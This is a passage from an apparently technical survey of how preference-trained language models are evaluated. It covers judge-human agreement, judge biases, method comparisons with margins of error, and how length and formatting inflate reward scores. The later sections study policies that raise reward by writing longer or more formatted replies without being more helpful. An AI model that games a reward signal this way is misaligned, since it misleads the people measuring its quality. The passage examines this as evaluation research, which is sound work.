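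In a more recent paper, *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) had two people and two newer judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, compare 175 pairs of booking dialogues. Agreement was 59.0% between a judge and a person and 47.4% between the two people. Without ties, the figures were 76.3% and 65.1%. Much of that rise is arithmetic, because people called a tie in 22% of their ratings and the judges very rarely did, so nearly all of those ratings counted as disagreements with the judges. One weakness is that language models played the users in these dialogues, and both the people and the judges were guessing which conversation a real user would have preferred.

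Other studies used judges for related tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), judges decided whether a reply broke a stated rule. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded on a five-point scale how far a reply endorsed a restriction. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge sorted replies into four classes by what happened to a claim after a user disputed it.

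| Study | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, with ties | 59.0% | 47.4% |
| Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, without ties | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | 80% and 62% (two raters) | 56% |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | kappa 0.52 | kappa 0.54 |

Current automatic judges agree with a person about as often as another person would, and sometimes more often. This can happen because a judge makes fewer random errors than people do. Under the noise model used earlier for HH-RLHF, two people agree on 63% of pairs, while a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with either of them on 70%. But a judge that shares people's bias toward long or confident replies could agree with them just as often.

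How good a judge looks also depends on which measure of human agreement it is compared with. Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, asked three experts whether suggestions for improving websites were useful. The experts' kappa was 0.38 when they worked alone and 0.72 after they had discussed their disagreements. The judge's kappa with the majority verdict was 0.48, or 0.59 with a newer model, which is higher than the experts' agreement alone but lower than their agreement after discussion. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns that averaging several people's ratings removes some of their individual quirks, so a judge can agree with the average more than two people agree with each other, even if it is no better a rater than they are.

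Similar averages can also hide errors on clear cases. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge and the human coders had almost the same kappa, but where both coders agreed on one of the four classes, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the classes were merged into "kept the claim" and "dropped it", so the judge mostly erred on the finer distinctions.

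Automatic judges agree with people most often when one reply is clearly better. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each conversation turn. The judge matched their most common label more often when more of the five agreed, but they were unanimous on only about a quarter of the items. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when the models were most unequal, but only about 70% of the time when they were similar in strength, as they are when researchers compare two training methods.

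At 70% agreement, the judge's choice differs from people's in 30 of every 100 comparisons. Suppose people prefer policy A's reply in 55 of the 100. If the disagreements are random, A's measured win rate is 52%, and a large enough test will still put A ahead. But if the judge favors policy B's style, 20 of the 30 disagreements might turn a win for A into a win for B, while only 10 go the other way. A's measured win rate is then 45%, and adding more prompts makes the wrong result look more certain.

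### Position, style and the choice of judge

Some of a judge's errors come from the order of the replies. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of very similar answers, made by running GPT-3.5 twice on the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. It chose whichever answer came first in another 30% of cases, and whichever came second in 5%. Claude-v1 was consistent in only 23.8%. These pairs were deliberately hard, and people might not have been able to tell them apart either.

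Researchers can deal with position bias by judging each pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard does, or by randomizing the order, as AlpacaEval does. When a verdict depends on position, neither method recovers the judge's real preference. These verdicts split evenly between the two policies, which pulls the win rate towards 50%.

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's preference for its own style. GPT-4 as a judge gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish whether models favor their own answers. Dubois and colleagues found that the choice of judge also affects other models' scores. On AlpacaEval, Mistral Large had a length-controlled win rate of 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5%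 when it judged itself. Mistral Large gave higher scores in general, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo from 19.3% to 28.9%, but it raised its own score by more. All three judges ranked the five models compared in the same order.

The ranking of models can change with the judge. When Li and colleagues ran Arena-Hard with four different judges, the correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo, but 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 for Llama 3 70B. Combining the judgments of the best two raised the correlation to 0.97 and reduced the advantage that GPT-4 Turbo had given to OpenAI's models.

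A judge may also be unable to tell which reply is correct. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and was then given its solution as a reference. In *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging instructions picked the correct reply only 56.6% of the time. Newer judges are much better at mathematics, but an older judge's errors still affect papers that use it to keep their results comparable with earlier work.

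Researchers who switch to a newer judge can no longer compare their results directly with those in earlier papers. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval 2 but GPT-4.1 for MT-Bench and the first version of Arena-Hard. The *arena hard* documentation for EvalScope, a common testing toolkit, still lists a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023 as the default judge for the same 500 Arena-Hard prompts. A 19% win rate under one judge is not equivalent to 19% under the other, and a new judge can even change which training method scores higher. MT-Bench is especially sensitive to a change of judge because its replies are graded without a baseline reply for comparison.

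If the company that runs a judge model withdraws it, nobody can score new policies on the same scale. Researchers would have to score the earlier policies again with a new judge, which is possible only if someone kept those policies or their replies.

### The case for automatic judges

A researcher can test a policy for $10 to $20 after every change to the training recipe, whereas a place on Chatbot Arena takes thousands of votes. Everyone uses the same prompts and baseline, and other teams can inspect the saved verdicts and the judge's explanations. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval's judge was also checked against 20,000 human annotations. Automatic judging is good enough to catch a training run that has gone badly wrong.

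Some biases also matter less when the policies are alike. If two policies write replies of the same length in the same style, a judge's bias toward length or headings gives neither an advantage. But preference training changes these features, and it may change them in the direction the bias favors.

### When labels, prompts and judge share a source

That risk is greatest when the judge and the annotator are related models. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, and AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a policy's replies with GPT-4 Turbo's own. A policy trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2 has therefore learned what one GPT-4 model rated highly and is judged by a closely related one. Tülu 3's preference data raises the same problem, since Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that GPT-4o scored its replies.

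*Preference Leakage* (2025) tested directly for this kind of favouritism. It studied judges that were the same model that generated a policy's training data, shared a line of descent with it, or belonged to the same model family. The judges favoured the related policies, and the paper describes this bias as harder to detect than previously known biases. The result applies most clearly to policies that imitate another model's text. GPT-4 wrote only some of the replies in UltraFeedback, so the effect there could be weaker.

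AlpacaEval takes some of its 805 prompts from HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant, so training a policy on either dataset exposes it to requests from the same crowdworkers or volunteers, even if the training data includes none of the exact test prompts.

Zheng and colleagues found that a judge's score can rise sharply with little change in a model's score on a knowledge test. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 selected ChatGPT conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95. With a training set almost 80 times as large, it reached 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the small set raised the score only from 35.2 to 37.3, while the large one raised it to 47.1. Part of the MT-Bench gain reflected real improvement, because a model that has only been pretrained is poor at conversation. But the judge gave the two fine-tuned models nearly the same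 score, although they were almost ten points apart on MMLU. Other researchers have since shown that even output with no real content can score highly on such tests.

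## Comparing alignment methods on the same data

Researchers who propose a new way to train on preferences usually support it by training copies of one model on the same preference pairs, using the new method and several existing ones, and having an automatic judge compare the results. Keeping the starting model and data the same helps isolate the effect of the method, but win rates also depend on how carefully the researchers tuned each method, which judge they used, and chance.

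### From HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback

Rafailov and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment when they introduced DPO in 2023. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small pretrained model, with SFT on the chosen replies in HH-RLHF and then with DPO on the pairs. They used GPT-4 to judge each method's replies against the ones crowdworkers had chosen. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen replies, and it did about as well as using a reward model to select the best of 128 samples.

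The researchers did not properly test PPO on dialogue. They tried a PPO-trained model that someone else had released, but found no prompt or sampling temperature (which controls how random the replies are) that made it better than the original Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in. They tested both DPO and PPO on summarization, where DPO won 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 57%.

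The researchers also compared GPT-4's judgments with people's, but only for summaries. People preferred DPO's summary to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, which would have put PPO ahead, and 54% of the time when also asked which was more concise. The researchers used the second set of instructions because the result was closer to people's preferences.

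Many later papers use the recipe behind the Zephyr chatbot. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 synthetic conversations, then train it on UltraFeedback and report its AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used this recipe to compare their own method with DPO and seven others. Four of the methods in that comparison appear in many later papers:

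- IPO sets a target for the gap between the two log-ratios and penalizes the squared distance from it, so too large a gap costs as much as too small a one.
- KTO needs no pairs. It takes single replies marked good or bad and compares each one's log-ratio with the policy's average drift.
- ORPO has no reference model. It combines SFT on the chosen replies with a term that raises their odds relative to the rejected replies.
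- SimPO also has no reference model. It scores a reply by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen reply to win by a set margin.

Suppose a chosen reply has 200 tokens and a total log-probability of -200, while the rejected reply has 100 tokens and a total of -120. The chosen reply is less likely as a whole, but its average log-probability per token is higher, at -1.0 against -1.2. SimPO multiplies these averages by β, so with β at 2 the scores are -2.0 and -2.4. The gap of 0.4 is below a required margin of 1, and the loss is -log σ(0.4 - 1), or 1.04. Meng and colleagues prefer this score because it resembles the quantity that guides generation. After DPO training, the chosen reply had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

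A current example of the recipe comes from October 2026. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, propose adjusting β while DPO runs. The DPO loss gives each pair a weight of σ(-z), where z is β times the gap between the log-ratios. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 when z reaches 0.5, and 0.12 when z reaches 2, so training gradually stops learning from pairs that the policy already orders correctly. LSC-DPO tries to keep z near a target, such as 0.4:

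$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta \, e^{-\eta (z - z^*)}$$

Here z* is the target and η controls how fast β changes. If z is 0.6 and η is 0.1, the update multiplies β by e to the power -0.02, which lowers it by 2%.

Both teams trained Llama-3-8B with nearly the same recipe, and Qu and colleagues added a newer model, Qwen3-8B. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Meng and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Qu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Qu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B |
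|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 19.2 | 17.2 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 19.7 | 16.8 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| ORPO | 12.2 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| LSC-DPO | – | 22.7 | 22.1 |

In each paper, the authors' own method scores highest. SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 points in the first paper, from 2024. When another team trained the same model for the second paper, SimPO led by only 0.5 points, and on Qwen it scored slightly below DPO. ORPO raised the SFT model's score by 6 points in the first paper and lowered it slightly in the second.

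The choice of method also matters less than the starting model and the replies used for training. In a second setup, Meng and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as a chatbot. They had it write five replies to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a reward model to choose the best and worst. DPO then scored 40.3 and SimPO 44.7. Changing the starting model and replies raised DPO's score by 22 points, while switching from DPO to SimPO added about 4.

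### How large a gap must be

If AlpacaEval 2's 805 verdicts were plain wins and losses, a win rate of 20% would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{805}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, ±2.8 points. For the difference between two policies tested on separate sets of prompts, it would be ±3.9, which is larger than LSC-DPO's lead of 3.5 points over DPO.

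The true margin is smaller for two reasons. First, the judge's graded verdicts vary less than plain wins and losses with the same average. Qu and colleagues report standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points, which would reduce the margin for a difference to about ±3.0. Second, both policies answer the same prompts, so a paired test can cancel some of the random variation if prompts that are hard for one policy tend to be hard for the other. A correlation of 0.5 between their results would reduce the margin further, to about ±2.2. At that margin, LSC-DPO's lead looks real, but SimPO's half-point lead over DPO in the same table is far too small to distinguish from chance.

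These margins account for the uncertainty from sampling prompts, but not for the variation between training runs. Training again with the same method but a different random order of the data would produce a somewhat different policy. If scores from repeated runs of each method had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin for comparing one run of each would grow from ±2.2 to about ±3.5 points, which is the size of LSC-DPO's lead. A paired test can't correct for this because it compares two particular policies, while the claim is about the methods used to train them.

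Choosing the best of several settings adds a further bias. Qu and colleagues tried eight values of the target z* on AlpacaEval 2, and their main results use the best one for each model. If all eight were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 1.6 points too high on average. The actual bias is probably smaller, since all the settings share the same prompts. Qu and colleagues had also narrowed the range to between 0.35 and 0.45 beforehand, on separate HH-RLHF data. But the choice within that range still changes LSC-DPO's lead over DPO, which makes the size of the lead hard to estimate. With a target of 0.40 for both models, the lead would be 3.5 points on Llama and 1.7 on Qwen. With 0.35, it would be 1.7 and 4.9.

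### What tuning does to a ranking

A single setting can change a method's score more than a switch to another method does. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO at five values of β:

| β | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 19.2 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

At the highest β, DPO did no better than the SFT model. Comparing the paper's method with DPO at a β of 0.10 would have shown a gain of 14 points. The paper instead compared it with DPO's best result and reported a gain of 3.5 points. That result came from the lowest β tested, and scores were still rising as β fell, so an even lower value might have made DPO a stronger competitor.

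Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues searched much more thoroughly for the best settings for eight methods in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (ICML, 2026). For most methods, they tried at least six values of β with up to four learning rates, which control how far each update moves the model. The experiments took 651 GPU-days. On Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback, the best β was 0.003 for DPO, 0.5 for ORPO and 1.0 for SimPO, so using the same β for every method would have been unfair.

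ORPO performed much better with a separate SFT stage. The original method combines SFT and preference training in one stage, and it had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% in an experiment that used only UltraFeedback. When Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT first and then trained with only the preference part of ORPO's loss, the win rate rose to 24.1%. DPO scored 23.4%, which is practically level given standard errors of about 0.8 points. In their main experiment, which used UltraChat for the SFT stage, adding a β to ORPO and tuning it brought a gain of 3.5 points.

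They conclude that after tuning, every method does about as well as DPO or worse. The remaining differences mostly correspond to whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise methods, whose loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies. Pointwise methods push the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately.

Suppose the chosen reply has a score of 1 and the rejected reply a score of -1. A pairwise loss based on the gap of 2 is -log σ(2), or 0.13. A simple pointwise loss is -log σ(1) - log σ(1), or 0.63. If both scores increase by 2, the gap and the pairwise loss stay the same, but the pointwise loss rises to 1.36 because the rejected reply now has a positive score. Pointwise training therefore keeps adjusting the scores for this pair even though their order is already right. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest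 that this uses up capacity the model could have used for harder pairs.

| Method | Type of loss | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics average, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1 | 30.8 |
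| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5 | 30.8 |

SimPO has the highest Arena-Hard score, but its margin of error (about ±1.9) overlaps with DPO's, and it scores lowest of the four pairwise methods on mathematics. Every pairwise method beats every pointwise one in both columns. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so chance alone would put all four pairwise methods on top once in 70 times (p = 0.014). The same split appeared on Mistral 7B. The mathematics result is especially useful because the answers can be checked without an LLM judge, though Gorbatovski and colleagues trained those models on mathematics pairs instead of UltraFeedback.

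The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The groups overlapped on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, and results were mixed on Llama 3.2 3B. When that 3B model summarized Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and APO-Zero, a pointwise method, did best. With 500 test posts, the margin of error is about ±2.5 points, so the test was too easy to rank them.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the amount of SFT data. With only 3% of UltraChat, the pointwise method ASFT did better than ORPO and SimPO, although it came last with the full set. Most methods reached at least 95% of their final score with 5% to 10% of the data.

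Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same benchmarks to choose settings and report results, which inflates the scores. They also tried more settings for some methods than for others. On the 8B model, they tried 18 combinations of β and learning rate for DPO, 24 for ORPO and only 7 for SimPO. SimPO had fewer chances of a lucky result, so its high Arena-Hard score probably doesn't come from extra tuning.

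### DPO against PPO

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO more directly than the original DPO paper had. They trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods on five datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. After SFT alone, the model had averaged 56.8 across six categories of skills.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
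| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |

PPO was ahead on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points, but the results varied by category. PPO did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). On instruction following, the category closest to helpfulness in dialogue, the two methods differed by only 0.1, although PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, one of the three tests in that category. Researchers who reported only AlpacaEval 2 would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from those who reported only truthfulness.

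In the same study, longer PPO training kept improving AlpacaEval scores while performance on school mathematics and on following precise instructions fell. Using one benchmark to decide when to stop training can therefore favour a policy that is getting worse on others.

### Comparing datasets

The choice of data mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 datasets. UltraFeedback gave the best average, 61.0, when they chose the winner in each pair by average aspect score, and 60.3 when they used the overall score. Nectar reached 59.2. HH-RLHF reached 58.1 with almost 160,000 pairs, and the first HelpSteer reached 58.0 despite having fewer than 10,000. Half a million pairs from a newer version of Stanford Human Preferences gave 56.9, about the same as SFT alone. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena lowered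 the average, mainly because safety dropped.

These averages are a rough guide to helpfulness. Training on HH-RLHF raised the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 65.6, which added 1.5 points to the six-category average. The total gain over SFT was 1.3 points, so without the improvement in truthfulness, HH-RLHF would have scored slightly below SFT. For UltraFeedback, truthfulness accounts for about half of the 4.2-point gain and instruction following for another third. None of the datasets changed the factual knowledge score by more than about a point.

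Djuhera and colleagues ran a similar comparison in November 2025 with five datasets and eight newer models. They used the same training settings throughout and averaged the results over 14 tests. They trained with DPO on all five datasets, including the ORPO mixture, which shares its name with a different training method. They also tested UltraMix, their own filtered mixture.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
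|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

TuluDPO was the best of the five original datasets on all eight models. It is also by far the largest, and with a fixed number of passes through the data, a larger dataset means more training. The comparison can therefore help a developer choose a dataset, but it doesn't show whether TuluDPO's individual pairs are better than those in the other datasets. The ranking of the other four datasets varied more between models. The ORPO mixture did better than UltraFeedback on three models and worse on the other five, and on SmolLM-3-3B it left the model slightly worse than SFT alone.

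UltraMix did better than TuluDPO on all eight models with 30% fewer pairs. Its first version, with about 170,000 pairs, was only 0.2 points ahead on Llama. It lagged on code and instruction following, so Djuhera and colleagues added 17,000 pairs, mostly on mathematics and code, and then 3,000 more for information seeking and reasoning. The final lead was 2.1 points. Because they revised the mixture in response to the same tests they reported, part of the lead may come from fitting those tests. They did find leads of 1.1 to 1.9 points on the six other models, though with the same 14 tests.

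The last 3,000 pairs raised Llama's average by 0.7 points, a surprisingly large effect for less than 2% of the data. Training each mixture several times would show how much of the gain comes from variation between runs.

The 14 tests cover knowledge, reasoning, common sense, mathematics, code and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. None contains an open-ended conversation. A policy could improve on all of them and still give worse advice to someone introducing a dog to a cat, so the results are weak evidence of helpfulness in dialogue, which UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 were designed to capture. Specialized data can also improve one skill and weaken another. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on a programming test from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on a science reasoning test from 55.0 to 45.1.

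### When a new judge reverses the result

Whether preference training appears to have improved a model can depend on the judge. Qu and colleagues had planned to use Arena-Hard, but OpenAI had retired the GPT-4 Turbo model that earlier papers used as the judge. They therefore used GPT-4.1 to re-judge the Llama-3-8B models that Meng and colleagues had released. They used both the original prompts and the hard prompts from Arena-Hard's second version, which has a much stronger baseline, o3-mini.

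| Model | Original prompts, GPT-4 Turbo | Original prompts, GPT-4.1 | New prompts, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.3 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 5.8 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0 | 7.7 | 0.5 |

The SFT model came last under the old judge, where preference training always helped, but it came first on both sets of prompts when GPT-4.1 was the judge. The margins of error in the new results are about 2 points or less, so sampling error can't explain the reversal.

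The change is also uneven. On the original prompts, the SFT model gained 23 points and CPO gained 17, while the other seven models moved by less than 5. A judge that was simply more generous or stricter would have changed all nine scores. The rank correlation between the two judges is 0.82 for the other seven models, but it falls to -0.15 when SFT and CPO are included.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 is less influenced by length. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT and CPO had raw win rates about a quarter below their length-controlled ones. These were the largest relative gaps of any method, which suggests that SFT and CPO produced the shortest replies. SLiC-HF, whose raw rate was higher than its length-controlled one, came last under GPT-4.1. But length can explain only part of the pattern, because GPT-4.1 preferred SimPO to R-DPO even though SimPO's replies seem to have been longer.

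GPT-4.1 may also be better at spotting mistakes that the older judge missed in fluent, polished replies. If so, preference training would have made the models more persuasive without making them more correct. But the evidence for a general loss of ability is weak. When Qu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B themselves, DPO raised its score on school mathematics from 49.2 to 55.0 and SimPO raised it to 52.5, though R-DPO lowered it to 39.6.

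A fault in the evaluation is also possible. A model that had learned to chat only from UltraChat scored 26.4, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained much more extensively, scored 22.3 under the old judge. That gap is surprising even with the change of judge. Errors such as a wrongly formatted prompt usually lower scores, so they would not easily explain a rise in just two models, but a mix-up of model files could. The second set of prompts doesn't rule out a mix-up, since the same files would have produced the same mistake there.

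The scores alone are not enough to choose between these explanations. That would require having GPT-4.1 judge the original 2024 replies, if they still exist, and having people compare a sample of SFT and DPO replies blind. Until then, the result is a good reason to distrust comparisons across judges, but weak evidence that preference training made these models less helpful.

Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results and relied on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, where preference training still looked beneficial. They disclosed the reversal in full, but the choice favours the benchmarks that agree with the expected result. It is also unclear which judge model produced their headline figure of 22.7%. They say they followed AlpacaEval 2's official settings, and according to Meng and colleagues, that benchmark's judge is the same GPT-4 Turbo model that OpenAI has retired. Qu and colleagues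 don't specify whether they ran those tests before the retirement or used a substitute.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare methods fairly, researchers should give each one the same starting model, the same pairs and a similar number of tuning runs. If the best value of a setting lies at the edge of the range tested, they should widen the range. They should choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. If they are comparing datasets, they should also train on equal numbers of pairs, so that they don't confuse quality with quantity.

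Researchers should train each method several times. This is practical for models of the usual size, since each run by Qu and colleagues took less than two hours on four GPUs. Five runs each of LSC-DPO and DPO would take about 80 GPU-hours. If runs vary by 1 point, as in the earlier example, the margin of error for the difference would shrink from ±3.5 to about ±2.5, and a lead of 3.5 points would be convincing.

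At least two judge models from different companies should compare the replies, and one should be unrelated to the model that labelled the training pairs. The researchers should also publish the replies so others can judge them again. People should read a sample, especially where the judges disagree. If the claim is about helpfulness, the prompts should come from real conversations and not only from exams.

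Few published comparisons meet all these conditions, but rankings from the others can still be useful. When two policies share a starting model, prompts and a judge, their scores share many sources of error, which largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Some gaps, such as the 12.6 points between DPO's best and worst β, are too large for any plausible error to remove. A developer training a similar model on similar data mainly needs to know what to try first, and a noisy ranking is good enough for that.

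Rankings are more trustworthy when they hold under different conditions. Pairwise losses had an advantage in several model families and on mathematics problems that needed no judge. SimPO scored higher than DPO on the original Arena-Hard prompts under both judges, but slightly lower on the new prompts.

Public votes also suggest an improvement. Google's Gemma-2-9B chatbot rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena after Meng and colleagues trained it with SimPO. But the training also used new replies from Gemma, labeled by a stronger reward model. Crediting SimPO with the rise would require the same voters to judge a version of the model trained with DPO on the same pairs.

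## How length, formatting and agreement with the user affect the labels

A training method can win a comparison because its policy has learned to produce what annotators like, such as long answers, tidy lists or agreement with the user. If a feature is more common in chosen replies than in rejected ones, a reward model trained on those labels learns to give higher scores to replies that have it, whether or not it helps anyone.

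If the longer reply wins 60% of the pairs in a dataset, a reward model whose only input is which reply is longer fits the labels best by scoring the longer one 0.41 higher, because σ(0.41) is 0.60. This difference is the same whether annotators simply liked long replies or the longer replies usually contained a step that the shorter ones left out. In the second case, length is only correlated with what annotators wanted, but a policy can still gain the 0.41 by adding words without the step.

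To test whether a feature causes approval, researchers have to change only that feature, for example by padding an answer with repetition, and ask people to choose again. Ordinary preference pairs rarely differ in only one feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if it gives no further information about a reply's true quality once the prompt and the reply's other features are known. They note that preference data alone can't fully determine which features are spurious.

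### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's benefit came from longer replies. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets:

- WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to questions.
- Stack has technical answers from StackExchange, labelled by upvotes.
- RLCD starts from HH-RLHF prompts. A language model wrote the better and worse replies under different instructions.

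On WebGPT, training more than doubled the average reply, from 100 to 230 tokens.

The researchers sorted replies into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. If the policy had learned only to write longer replies, rewards within a bin would not have risen. Gains within bins accounted for 2% of the total improvement on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% figure is uncertain because few of the trained policy's replies were as short as the original ones. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. The rest of the improvement was not necessarily due to padding, since useful detail also makes replies longer.

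Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{\text{target}} - 1\right|$$

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a reply of exactly that length earns 1, and a reply of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5, whatever it says. These are the win rates against the SFT model:

| Dataset | PPO, learned reward model | PPO, length formula | Longest of eight SFT replies |
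|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

With 500 test prompts per dataset, the standard error is about 2 points, so the first two columns show no clear difference. The judges were language models, which may have favoured longer replies, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT replies was longer on average than the length-trained policy's reply but won far less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. More worryingly, reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did no better than a formula that ignores the reply's content.

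The labels favoured length only mildly. The longer reply was preferred in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT (labelled by annotators), 59.6% on Stack (by upvotes) and 63.1% on RLCD (by instructions). Yet among eight replies to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Tracking individual pairs through training showed that the reward models learned almost nothing from most of them. In most of the pairs they learned easily, the label favoured the longer reply. In nearly all their confident mistakes, they scored the longer reply higher when the label favoured the shorter one. A slight tendency in the labels can therefore become a strong one in the reward model if it is the easiest pattern to learn.

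More recent measurements of labels look similar. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen replies were slightly longer than rejected ones and that politeness markers were almost equally common in both. Reward models have changed more: an older one, DeBERTa, rewarded verbosity, but some of the best current ones overcorrect and penalize it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found this in *One Bias After Another* by testing reward models on school mathematics questions, whose answers can be shortened or lengthened without becoming wrong.

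### Formatting

Reward models can also prefer replies with bold text or exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu and colleagues looked for cases where such preferences conflict with what people chose. They started from 140,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena and kept English, single-turn conversations without code. In each pair they selected, one reply was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the voter preferred the shorter one. The resulting test, Arena-StyleConflict, has 1,000 pairs.

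Five open reward models agreed with the voters on 32.8% of these pairs on average, well below chance. The worst scored 20.3% and the best 50.7%.

The test exaggerates the problem somewhat because it includes only votes against the longer reply. If longer replies are usually better, many of those votes are mistakes, and an accurate reward model would disagree with them. But this can't easily explain a score of 33%. If voters were right 75.5% of the time, as in the earlier estimate for HH-RLHF, a perfect reward model would score that low only if the longer reply were truly better in about 86% of all such pairs.

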